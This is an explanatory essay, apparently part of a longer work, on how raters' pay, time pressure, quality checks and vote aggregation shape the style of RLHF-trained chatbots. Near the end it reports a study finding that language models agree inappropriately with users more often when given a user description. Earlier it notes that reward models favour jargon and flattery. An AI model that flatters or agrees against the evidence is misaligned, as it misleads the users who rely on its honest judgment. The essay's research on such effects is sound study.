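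Employers can narrow the meaning of a vague word as a project goes on. Mercor advises clients to record workers' questions and the resulting decisions in a shared spreadsheet, update the instructions, and give workers regular feedback. After a few weeks, raters may know quite precisely what the client means by "natural", even if the word in the guide hasn't changed.

Quality checks can have a stronger effect because they can decide which raters stay. In a gold-standard check, the designers answer some of the tasks themselves and compare the raters' answers with theirs. This catches people who click at random. For a pair of rain poems, though, the designers' answer is only their own preference. If they prefer the poem with the washing line and enforce that choice, they can remove the 70 of 100 raters who liked the rhyming poem and keep only the 30 who agreed with them.

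Scoring raters by how often they agree with one another favours the majority's taste. Suppose a project consists only of comparisons between rhymed and unrhymed poems, and 70 raters always choose the rhymed poem while 30 never do. A rater who likes rhyme agrees with the other raters about 70 per cent of the time, and one who dislikes it about 29 per cent of the time. If the employer removes 20 of the 30 for low agreement, rhymed poems win 87.5 per cent of comparisons, up from 70 per cent, even though nobody has changed their mind. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the scores of a rhymed and an unrhymed poem rises from 0.85 to 1.95.

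An agreement score penalises raters for unusual taste as well as for carelessness. Showing raters some of the same pairs twice, as Leder and colleagues did with paintings and faces, would help employers to tell the two apart.

An agreement score removes fewer raters with unusual taste when that taste affects only a small part of their work. Suppose poems make up one task in ten, and all raters agree with one another 80 per cent of the time on everything else. Those who like rhyme then have an overall agreement of about 79 per cent and those who dislike it about 75 per cent, a difference an employer could easily overlook. A rater with unusual taste in poetry could pass such a check for months on a general project, but would be much more likely to fail on a project devoted to poetry.

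## Time, pay and attention

A developer can't tell from a rater's choice alone whether the rater read the two rain poems carefully or only glanced at them.

Rushed raters can push a model towards a particular style only if they tend to take the same shortcut. If they click at random, they only dilute the taste that raters share. Suppose that 70 of 100 raters would choose the rhymed poem if they had time, and that 40 of the 100, with the same mix of tastes as the rest, have to rush. If those 40 click at random, the rhymed poem gets 62 votes, 42 from the careful raters and 20 from the rushed ones, and the gap between the poems' scores falls from 0.85 to 0.49. If all 40 choose the rhymed poem because it is easier to follow at a glance, it gets 82 votes and the gap rises to 1.52.

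### Five minutes for a task

Much of the evidence about raters' working conditions comes from organisations that campaign to improve them. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) is a study of data workers in the United States by the advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which is part of the Communications Workers of America. They surveyed 160 workers and interviewed 15 of them between April and July 2025.

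The sample was not random, because the organisers recruited through social media and workers' own networks. The introduction to the questionnaire, TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, lists supporting worker organisations as one of the organisers' aims. Unhappy workers were probably more likely to reply. The respondents also included search raters and content writers, so the percentages cover more than just people who compare chatbot answers.

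The median wage was $15 an hour, for a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 per cent said they were paid for this time. For a worker with the median wage and hours, three unpaid hours reduce the effective wage to about $13.60 an hour.

Vendors often set an average estimated time for each task. Of the 69 per cent of respondents who had to meet these times, more than half said the times were often too short for accurate work. One fact-checker on Google projects described having five minutes per task under close monitoring. A former worker for Scale AI's Outlier described projects with an average of five minutes per task, where a task could involve reading an essay-length text, grading it and writing feedback.

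At 240 words a minute, a rater needs about four minutes and ten seconds to read two 500-word replies once. A five-minute limit would leave 50 seconds to check facts, compare the replies and explain the choice. Reading two 650-word replies once would take longer than the limit. The rain poems total 44 words and take 11 seconds to read, so the limit would hardly matter for them. Two 2,000-word stories would take nearly 17 minutes.

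Raters can lose pay by taking extra care. A worker for Telus, another vendor, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that someone who spends ten minutes on a five-minute task gets paid for five. At $15 an hour, that is $1.25 for ten minutes of work, or $7.50 an hour. The Telus worker was talking about checking YouTube videos, but the Outlier worker said that on some AI training projects, a task expires at its maximum time and the worker gets nothing.

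More than 60 per cent of respondents at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because the time was too short, and a third did so every week. Skipping may be the honest response, but if raters skip the long stories, the developer receives fewer judgments of them, and more of those judgments come from people who read fast or skim.

Twenty per cent of respondents in the study said they got tasks for which they lacked adequate training several times a day, 26 per cent said several times a week and 37 per cent at least once a month, while 13 per cent said never. The study's most quoted figure, that 87 per cent regularly get such tasks, seems to include everyone who didn't answer "never". The 46 per cent who said several times a week or more fit "regularly" better.

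Google used to encourage its raters to skip specialised answers if they lacked the expertise to judge them. In late 2024, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. Someone who knows no chemistry can still judge whether a chemistry answer is friendly and neatly laid out, so the change could give style more influence over ratings of technical answers.

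### Targets, suspensions and unpaid training

Raters also have reasons to guess what their employer wants. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025), an article in The Nation, describes about 1,400 raters who worked on Google's AI products for GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi. There had been 1,800 in January 2025. Generalists started at $16 an hour, and "super raters", who usually had a master's degree or a doctorate, earned $20 or more. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* relays an earlier Bloomberg report that people reviewing Google's Bard worked at great speed for as little as $14 an hour.

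GlobalLogic expected its content moderators to be 97 per cent accurate while forbidding them to ask each other too many questions. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas described the same target to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, and said the guidance didn't cover the range of AI answers workers had to rate. In matters of taste, such a target gives raters who need the job a reason to predict the approved answer instead of choosing for themselves.

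The former Outlier worker said that managers treated subjective projects as objective. When a reviewer without the worker's business expertise marked down one of their answers, managers recommended doing more good tasks to raise the average instead of appealing, because handling an appeal took too much work. Nearly a third of survey respondents had been suspended, usually without pay, and only 14 per cent thought the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear. Under those conditions, raters may prefer the answer that is easiest to defend to an unknown reviewer, and a poem that rhymes and mentions rain is probably easier to defend than one about somebody's washing.

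The firings in Fraizer's article are indirect evidence of a penalty for disagreement, because they followed union organising, not unusual ratings. One organiser, Ricardo Levario, lost his job within hours of the company's reply to his whistleblower complaint. The company also banned its social channels during working hours, soon after organisers used them to circulate a survey about pay. Raters who can't talk to colleagues have fewer ways to find out what a vague instruction means. GlobalLogic declined to comment, and Google said that Hitachi was responsible for the workers' conditions.

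Raters can also go unpaid while they learn the instructions. In the American survey, 53 per cent of respondents said they were not paid for time spent on qualifying tests, and 26 per cent said the same of training. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors, describes time spent on training and meetings at Outlier as mostly unpaid. If raters lose money by reading a style guide properly, they may make hasty judgments even when the guide is excellent.

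### Answers without a preference behind them

Even a rater with unlimited time may have no opinion to give. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions on different occasions often gave answers that were only weakly related. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to raters and distinguishes four kinds of response. Its examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies. Each example shows the scores one person gave the same reply on different occasions.

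| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only the need to answer | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
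| Measurement artifact | Inattention or a misunderstanding of the task | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing with a political opinion scored 63 and 85 | Train on it |

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest four checks. A developer can show raters the same item again later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of the two answers, or see whether a rater takes a similar position on related items. For choices between two answers, the first check is the share of repeated choices that match. Guessing would produce a share near one half. These checks can't detect a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting", because that rater's answers are still consistent.

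The team counted two scores out of 100 as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in raters' own scores. They first looked at pairs of similar items scored by the same person. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (about 20 per cent) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where 100 people scored how harmful various requests were, 240 of 673 pairs (about 36 per cent) were inconsistent. The PRISM result depends heavily on which pairs the researchers count, and a broader count in the paper's appendix gives about 55 per cent.

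They then examined 44 PRISM cases in which one person's scores for identical replies to the same request differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as genuine. The team had selected only inconsistent cases, so the 57 per cent that were non-attitudes can't be taken as a share of all ratings. The classification also depended on the researchers' view of whether anyone could plausibly care about the reply. They thought nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they classified every inconsistently scored greeting as a non-attitude.

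The cases closest to creative work all fell under constructed preferences. One person asked for a small story about chicken and dumplings, received advice on writing a cookbook, and scored the reply 100 once and 50 another time. The reply could seem thoughtful or useless depending on whether the reader was in the mood for a cookbook or wanted a story. Similarly, a rater might prefer the washing-line poem after reading ten rhymed ones, but the rhymed poem after a morning of gloomy free verse.

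*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a smaller test that used choices instead of scores. Ten people repeated their comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, people would be expected to match their earlier choices at that rate if they had a favourite in every pair but chose it only 80 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The researchers found the "slightly better" choices too unreliable and kept only the "much better" ones for testing models. Developers who discard the strength of a preference can't filter out the less reliable choices in this way.

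The best-known result from Ghafouri and colleagues concerns harm and uses a different measure from the 15-point difference. For each PluriHarms rater, they divided the variation in scores within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variation expected in a random set of requests that the same person had scored. Raters with a below-median ratio, whom the researchers considered more consistent, gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the others. When the researchers removed the less consistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful reversed for 18.6 per cent of requests.

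That result shows that the choice of raters matters, but I doubt it shows which raters had genuine preferences.

A rater who gives 100 to every request about self-harm looks perfectly consistent because their scores don't vary within the theme. Someone who gives 90 to a request for methods and 20 to a request for help looks less consistent, although they may have read more carefully. Severe raters could therefore score well partly because of how the measure works. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

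The team also considered whether the inconsistency was just inattention, but it persisted among people who had passed attention checks. Neither demographic nor psychological traits predicted it well, so a developer can't avoid the problem by hiring a different kind of person. Repeating some tasks is cheap, though. In the team's worked example, repeating 5 per cent of the tasks adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

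The team also advises developers to review unusually fast ratings. Speed can be misleading, though, because people decide quickly when they have a clear favourite. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) builds this into a model of choice:

S(t) = (r_B − r_A) × t + random noise

Here t is time, and r_A and r_B are the rater's scores for the two answers. The rater chooses B when S reaches ½ and A when it reaches −½. With standard noise, the chance of choosing B is the same as in the Bradley-Terry model, and a wider gap between the scores leads to a faster decision. A pair that splits raters 90/10 takes about 23 per cent less time on average than one that splits them 70/30. This result rests on an assumption about how people decide rather than on measurements of paid raters, but it is a good reason not to discard every fast answer.

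### Length, confidence and tidy formatting

Raters who can't check everything may rely on what they can see quickly, such as an answer's length, layout and how sure it sounds. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested the effect of confidence by giving several language models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. One group of crowd workers scored the answers' overall quality, a second marked errors and a third judged how assertive the answers were. The researchers also checked a sample for errors themselves.

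The workers missed factual errors, and missed more in assertive answers. Quality scores also rose with perceived assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), although good answers may sound more confident. The workers were not careless, because when the researchers slipped in replies written for a different request, workers scored them lower more than 97 per cent of the time. But they also marked those replies as containing more factual errors, even though the number of errors in a reply shouldn't depend on the request. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their judgment of the facts.

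Hosking and colleagues didn't vary how much time the workers had, so their study can't show that rushing made the workers easier to persuade with confident answers. They found preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same level of quality. The models differed in other ways, so RLHF may not be the cause.

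The evidence on length covers both raters' choices and the effect of training on them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that Singhal and colleagues found in 2024 that longer answers are over-represented among the winners in preference datasets. It also cites work by Eisenstein and colleagues in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight bias towards length. Some of this preference may be sensible, because a longer answer can contain more of what the user needs.

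In *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese-language reward models, human raters tended to favour the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large, though neither tendency was strong. Time pressure could push raters towards either answer, since they might take length as a sign of effort or resent having to read so much.

Raters aren't responsible for every preference a reward model learns. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares people's choices with those of four reward models on answers altered to have more structure, jargon, vagueness or flattery. The reward models' preferences were closest to people's on structure and also similar on flattery, but the models favoured jargon and vagueness much more than people did. If a chatbot trained with such a reward model writes in jargon, hiring more patient raters might not solve the problem.

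The claim that rushed raters make chatbots wordy or overconfident is a reasonable inference from separate findings: workers say they have to rush, raters trust confident answers too much, and training can amplify a preference for length. None of these studies directly tested whether time pressure changes a model's style, which would require randomly giving some raters five minutes and others twenty, then training a model on each group's choices.

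### Raters who use chatbots

A rater can also save time by asking a chatbot which answer is better. Tech Times' *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that several contractors who reviewed ChatGPT prompts and helped train OpenAI's models lost their jobs after using AI tools. Their agencies managed more than 10,000 contractors and were auditing them for AI use. The number of dismissals would not show how common the practice is, because audits miss people who hide it well.

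When a rater does this, the chatbot's preference enters the data as a human one. Suppose 20 of the 100 raters of the rain poems use a chatbot that always picks the rhymed poem, and the other 80 split 70/30 as before. The rhymed poem now gets 76 votes, and the gap between the scores rises from 0.85 to 1.15. The developer has no reason to suspect that 20 of the 100 choices came from one chatbot.

A chatbot that replaces a human rater can have different preferences. In *Cheems*, GPT-4o tended to choose whichever answer came second, while human raters showed no significant preference for either position. The language models tested as judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* favoured vague and flattering answers more than people did.

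Ordinary quality checks might even favor raters who consult a chatbot. Raters who use the same chatbot will tend to agree with one another, and may repeat their earlier choices more reliably than people who read the poems themselves. Reversing the order of the poems could catch some of these raters, if their chatbot still picks whichever poem comes second.

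## How conflicting judgments become one score

When raters disagree about two answers, a developer can train on the majority's choice for each pair or fit one reward model to every vote. Majority voting reduces the share of votes that reflect a minority taste before training starts. Keeping every vote preserves that share, but training can still make the minority taste almost disappear.

Suppose raters compare spare and ornate versions of short stories, and 30 per cent of raters always prefer the spare version while 70 per cent always prefer the ornate one. If the developer shows each pair to three raters and records only the majority's choice, the spare version wins when at least two of the three prefer it. The chance of that is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 21.6 per cent. With nine raters per pair, it falls to about 10 per cent, so adding raters makes the minority's preference less likely to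 be recorded as the winner.

Majority voting makes sense when there is a right answer. If raters are checking a date and each is right 70 per cent of the time, a majority of nine is right about 90 per cent of the time. When raters judge style, majority voting removes minority tastes in the same way it removes mistakes.

If the developer pools all the votes instead, the spare version scores 0.85 lower than the ornate one. The effect on the trained model depends on β, the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The table shows how often the trained model would write spare prose.

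| β | All votes pooled | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 21.6% |
| 0.5 | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| 0.1 | about once in 4,800 replies | about once in 400,000 replies |

These figures assume that the model can write in only two styles, that it starts out equally likely to use either, and that training reaches the optimum. Real training stops short of it, so a real model would probably keep more of the minority style. Recruiting a wider panel of raters could raise the 30 per cent, but the same calculation would apply to any remaining minority.

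A forced choice also hides how many people would have accepted the losing answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark answers as acceptable or not, with three people judging three answers to each of 107 questions. For 79 per cent of the questions, a majority accepted at least two answers, so picking a single winner would have discarded at least one that most of them accepted. But the participants accepted 65 per cent of all the answers, and if they had accepted that many at random, a majority would still have accepted at least two answers for about 80 per cent of the questions. The study is therefore better evidence that people are often content with several answers than that they agree on which ones.

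### What a pooled reward model learns

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what a single reward model learns when raters' choices depend on hidden context, meaning anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's input, such as who the rater is or which criterion they applied. They proved that the model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

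Under Borda count, which ranks answers by their average win rate against the others, the order of two answers can depend on a third. Suppose 60 of 100 raters like an ornate story best, then a spare one, then a comic one, while the other 40 like the spare one best, then the comic one, then the ornate one. The ornate story beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time. The spare story beats the ornate one only 40 per cent of the time but always beats the comic one, so it comes first with an average of 70 per cent, although the ornate story would have won without the comic one.

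Raters can exploit this. If the 60 who like ornate prose pretend to prefer the comic story to the spare one, the spare story's average drops to 40 per cent and their favourite wins. Paid raters would rarely know enough about the other votes to try it, but an organised group of users voting on a public site might.

Borda count also largely ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. If the information is worth 10 points to each of the 20 per cent who need it and minus one point to each of the others, it is worth an average of 1.2 points per student. But answers that include it would lose 80 per cent of comparisons, so the chatbot would learn to leave it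 out.

Pooling still ranks answers by how much people like them on average if individual opinions scatter around that average independently and in the same pattern for every answer. This condition fails when a style that some people love and others hate is compared with one that everybody finds acceptable. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, because a click doesn't record how much the rater cared. They warn against simply giving strong feelings more weight, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

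### Preference collapse and preference matching

Even a perfect reward model would not stop a language model from losing minority preferences. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) give the example of two answers that split raters 51 to 49. A model trained only to maximise reward always gives the answer the majority prefers. The researchers use the term "preference collapse" for this near-total loss of a minority preference.

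The usual penalty discourages collapse, but it also preserves the reference model's tendencies, so the trained model can fail to favor a style that most raters prefer. Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers with two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model often gave one answer in a pair a vastly higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. The researchers suspect length is partly responsible, because every extra word lowers an answer's probability. But a style covers a huge number of possible answers, so a large gap in probability between two answers doesn't necessarily mean the model strongly favors one style over another.

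Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the usual penalty. Training now maximises the average of

r(x,y) − log π(y|x)

The first term is the answer's reward. The second is larger for improbable answers, so it encourages the model to vary its replies. At the optimum, an answer's probability is proportional to exp(r(x,y)), and a 70/30 split among raters becomes a 70/30 split in the model's writing.

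The plain version failed on real text because it also encouraged the countless possible answers that are nonsense. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, which measures how unpredictable its text is, rose from about 7 to more than 2,300. The researchers then applied the new term only to answers to which the reference model gave a high enough probability, and kept the ordinary penalty for the rest. With this version, a measure of the mismatch between the language model and the reward model fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

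In the Llama test, perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64 and the average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens (words or pieces of words). Entropy, a measure of variety, fell from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the method is designed to encourage variety. The developer also has to decide which requests are matters of taste, because Xiao and colleagues want matching only where there is no single correct answer.

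Matching can also please fewer people than ignoring the minority. Suppose 70 per cent of users prefer ornate prose and 30 per cent prefer spare prose. If every reply is ornate, 70 per cent of replies suit the user. If the model writes ornate prose 70 per cent of the time and spare prose otherwise, without knowing who is asking, only 58 per cent do (0.7² + 0.3²). Matching makes more sense if people want variety or ask for several drafts.

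### Keeping the spread of opinion

A reward model can predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method for this called distributional preference learning. In one version, the reward model outputs an average score and a variance, which measures how far opinions spread around that average. It trains on ordinary comparisons, without needing a record of who made them.

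The researchers tested their method on Anthropic's early preference data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The text of the answers could explain 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers mixed the two. The method detected that raters were applying different standards, although nothing in the data identified those standards.

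The researchers then scored each answer near the bottom of its range, which penalises answers that divide opinion. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1 per cent of the time. The most cautious distributional model did so 13.4 per cent of the time, but was two percentage points less accurate at judging helpfulness.

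*Diverging Preferences* (2024) supports storing the spread of raters' judgments. It reports that single-score reward models gave similar rewards whether raters had agreed or not. Nearly all the distributional models it tested, which output a spread of scores, predicted preferences about as accurately as the single-score models and could also flag divisive answers.

Marking down answers flagged as divisive is a sensible way to avoid dangerous advice, but in fiction it would favour inoffensive stories over ones that some readers love. The spread of scores also doesn't identify who disagrees, so a developer can't use it alone to give spare prose to the readers who want it.

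### Modelling each rater

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) stores each rater's identity and trains a model to predict how that person would rate a new online comment for toxicity. A developer specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury, such as half women and half men, and the system draws 100 juries that fit. It averages the predicted ratings within each jury, takes the median of those averages as the verdict, and shows how each simulated juror voted.

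The predictions for individual raters were off by an average of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 4. A standard model that gave one prediction per comment was off by 0.90, and a version given raters' demographic groups but not their identities was off by 0.81. Much of what the system learned was therefore about individuals. When 16 online moderators each designed a jury, the juries changed an average of 13.6 per cent of decisions from toxic to non-toxic or the reverse.

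Gordon and colleagues suggest that an amateur poster designer could assemble a jury from different artistic schools. A fiction magazine could fill nine of the 12 seats with raters who like spare prose. Demographic categories would be a poor way to find those raters. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) found that groups based on values inferred from raters' judgments predicted those judgments far better than the same number of demographic groups did.

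The method needs a record of each rater's choices and often of private characteristics, which could leak. Whoever picks the jury can pick a biased one, and Gordon and colleagues worry that a company could use the jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. The method makes the developer choose the weights openly, but the final verdict is still a single number, so jurors in the minority can lose as they would in an ordinary vote.

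### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate reward model for each group of raters and trains a single language model to serve the least satisfied group as well as possible. It finds the groups automatically by assigning each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, retraining each model on the choices of the raters assigned to it, and repeating. Each step of the language model's training then raises the reward for whichever group currently has the lowest.

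The team first tested an ordinary reward model. With two groups of equal size, it predicted one group's choices with 70 per cent accuracy. When the other group was ten times as large, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 42 per cent, worse than guessing. A language model trained on the ordinary reward beat its starting version 55.1 per cent of the time by the majority's standards and 45.1 per cent by the minority's. With MaxMin, both figures rose, to 57.5 per cent for the majority and 60.0 per cent for the minority.

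That result is encouraging, but the test was small. GPT-4 both simulated the raters and judged the results, and with only 50 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about seven percentage points. The developer must also choose the number of groups in advance.

Some tastes are easier to reconcile than others. In another of the team's experiments, 80 per cent of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones, and MaxMin produced reviews that were both. But a story can't be both wholly spare and wholly ornate. If each group gains equally from its favourite style, MaxMin would produce half the stories in each, and only half of all the stories would reach someone who likes their style. The split would be the same if the minority were 1 per cent of users instead of 30.

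Groups can also overlap. Someone might belong to one group that likes spare prose and another that likes comic stories, but can receive only one reply. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) therefore looks for guarantees that hold for many overlapping groups at once. It relies on a chatbot with user accounts being able to answer different people differently.

### A reward model for each user

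Personalised reward models take that idea furthest. Training a separate model for every user is usually impractical, so *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes a system that combines shared reward functions with different weights for each person. One function might reward short sentences and another vivid description. The system estimates a new user's weights from a few comparisons, choosing each one based on the user's previous answers. After five answers, it predicted a new user's preferences better than a standard reward model did.

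Another approach infers a list of numbers that represents the user, and trains both the reward model and the language model to use it. The method in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) needs several comparisons from the same person, which developers have if they group the comparisons by rater. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) develops a similar method to counter the bias towards majority preferences.

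The drawback is that developers must store an identity with each vote, question every new user and keep a record of their taste. The system's guesses about taste also have to be accurate. In the example where 70 per cent of users favour ornate prose, a system that identifies a user's taste correctly 65 per cent of the time pleases fewer people than one that writes ornate prose for everybody.

A more serious worry is that a model that learns what a user likes will also learn that the user likes agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models 3,298 messages written to elicit agreement when the models should have objected. Placing a description of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6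 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase.

The users in that study were invented, and the researchers described them in the prompt instead of training personalised reward models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that people's recorded choices favour the more agreeable answer only slightly, and in one of the three datasets hardly at all. Pooling may therefore reduce the influence of users who always reward agreement. A personal reward model could be worse than a description in the prompt because it would learn such a user's preference without other users' choices to offset it.

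A personalised model doesn't have to flatter its user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that information about the user did not increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1, although stored user profiles were associated with more agreement with the user in other models. A developer could also limit the personal weights to matters such as sentence length and use a shared reward for facts and advice. That separation would be harder for a request such as "tell me honestly whether my story is any good", where the user's taste and wish for praise both favour the same answer.

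### Whether averaging trivial tastes is harmless

Many stylistic choices would not need these methods. Few people care much whether a reply begins with "Sure" or "Certainly". According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), which summarises the work of Shirali and colleagues, the gap between pooled RLHF and a plain average of individuals' choice probabilities depends on how much people's preferences vary. If nearly everyone has similar tastes, pooling distorts little.

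Small mismatches can add up, though. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that one user can be in the minority on formality, detail and style all at once. If 30 per cent of users are in the minority on each of these, independently, only 34 per cent share the majority's taste on all three. With ten such choices, fewer than 3 per cent do. A default made of majority choices could therefore suit almost nobody completely, even if most people find it tolerable.

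An unwanted default is much less of a problem because users can ask for something else, but they have to know what to ask for, and the model has to be able to do it. Sorensen found that the usual training to follow instructions makes models worse at adapting to subjective judgments and at producing varied answers when many would be valid.

A choice can also be trivial for most raters and important to a few. Suppose that 80 of 100 people slightly prefer long, flowing sentences, while the other 20 read with difficulty and need short ones. The vote would still be 80 to 20 if those 20 only slightly preferred short sentences. Developers usually discard the strength of each preference, but keeping it could help to tell the two cases apart.

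## How slight preferences become a default style

A model's default style is the words, punctuation and plots it uses when nobody asks for anything particular. Few raters care much about a single adjective or dash, but training can turn a slight preference into something the model does most of the time. Much of the research on this effect concerns scientific vocabulary, because researchers can compare millions of texts from before and after ChatGPT's release.

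### Words that appear after the base model

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) counted words in 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Between 2020 and 2024, "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words. They identified 21 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscores", that had become much more common for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT overused when it wrote abstracts. All 21 were far rarer in Wikipedia, news and older abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, so ChatGPT probably didn't come to overuse them by imitating ordinary text.

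To find out when in training such habits appear, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared the base version of Meta's small model Llama 3.2 3B with the "instruct" version, which Meta had trained to act as an assistant, partly with DPO on preference data. Both versions were given the first half of each of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 and wrote a continuation.

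The instruct version used "underscore" as a verb 124.9 times per million words, compared with 4.3 for the base model. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4. The instruct version used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of them more often than the scientists had in the real second halves.

Some of the increases are less impressive than they look. "Nuanced" rose by 8,342 per cent, but from 0.6 uses per million words, which is only one or two uses in a corpus of 2.3 million words. "Radar" rose by 2,590 per cent, probably because several abstracts were about radar and only the instruct version stayed on the subject. Juzek and Ward consider preference data the most plausible cause of the new vocabulary, but Meta had also trained the instruct version on worked examples and for safety, so this comparison can't separate the effect of preference data from that of the rest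 of post-training.

Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026), in *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, extended the comparison to six model families and 42,000 abstracts. They recorded how often a word appears in passages of fixed length by humans (H), the base model (B) and the instruct model (I), and gave each word the score

min(I − H, I − B) − max(0, B − H)

If a word appears in 2 per cent of human passages, 3 per cent of the base model's and 8 per cent of the instruct model's, its score is (8 − 3) − (3 − 2), or 4 percentage points. The subtraction removes overuse that the base model already had. The highest scores went to ordinary words such as "to", "these" and "furthermore", so the change goes well beyond a few showy verbs. Most of the instruct models also moved towards words of French or Latin origin, which often sound more formal in English. Ming and colleagues acknowledge that their score, too,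 can't distinguish the effect of worked examples from that of preference data.

### A preference of 52.4 per cent

If raters caused the new vocabulary, people should prefer texts that contain it. In a 2025 study, Juzek and Ward scored each word by its percentage increase in frequency from the base model to the instruct model, divided by 1,000. "Nuanced" scored about 8.3, and an ordinary word such as "of" scored almost zero. A text's score was the sum of its words' scores.

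The instruct model wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. Juzek and Ward kept only versions of 90 to 110 words and discarded any that contained one of the 21 notorious words from their earlier study, because people might recognise those as signs of AI. From the remaining 8,710, they chose 30 pairs. Each pair matched a high-scoring version of an abstract (7.2 on average) with a low-scoring version of the same abstract (1.7 on average) that was almost the same length.

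They recruited 400 participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. They limited recruitment to the Global South, because AI companies often hire raters there, and to countries where English is official or widely used. Ninety per cent of participants were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. Their average age was 30. Each participant saw 20 of the pairs.

Juzek and Ward excluded nearly half of the participants: 158 for failing attention checks, 18 for answering too fast and 11 for completing too few items. This left 4,039 choices. The exclusions make the data cleaner but less like the data from a rating job, where some people skim. Juzek and Ward think it possible that hurried raters treat words such as "underscore" as a sign of quality. If so, the exclusions may have removed the people with the strongest preference for those words.

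The remaining participants chose the high-scoring version over the low-scoring one 52.4 per cent of the time. A result this far from 50 per cent would be unlikely if people were choosing at random (chi-square test, p < 0.01).

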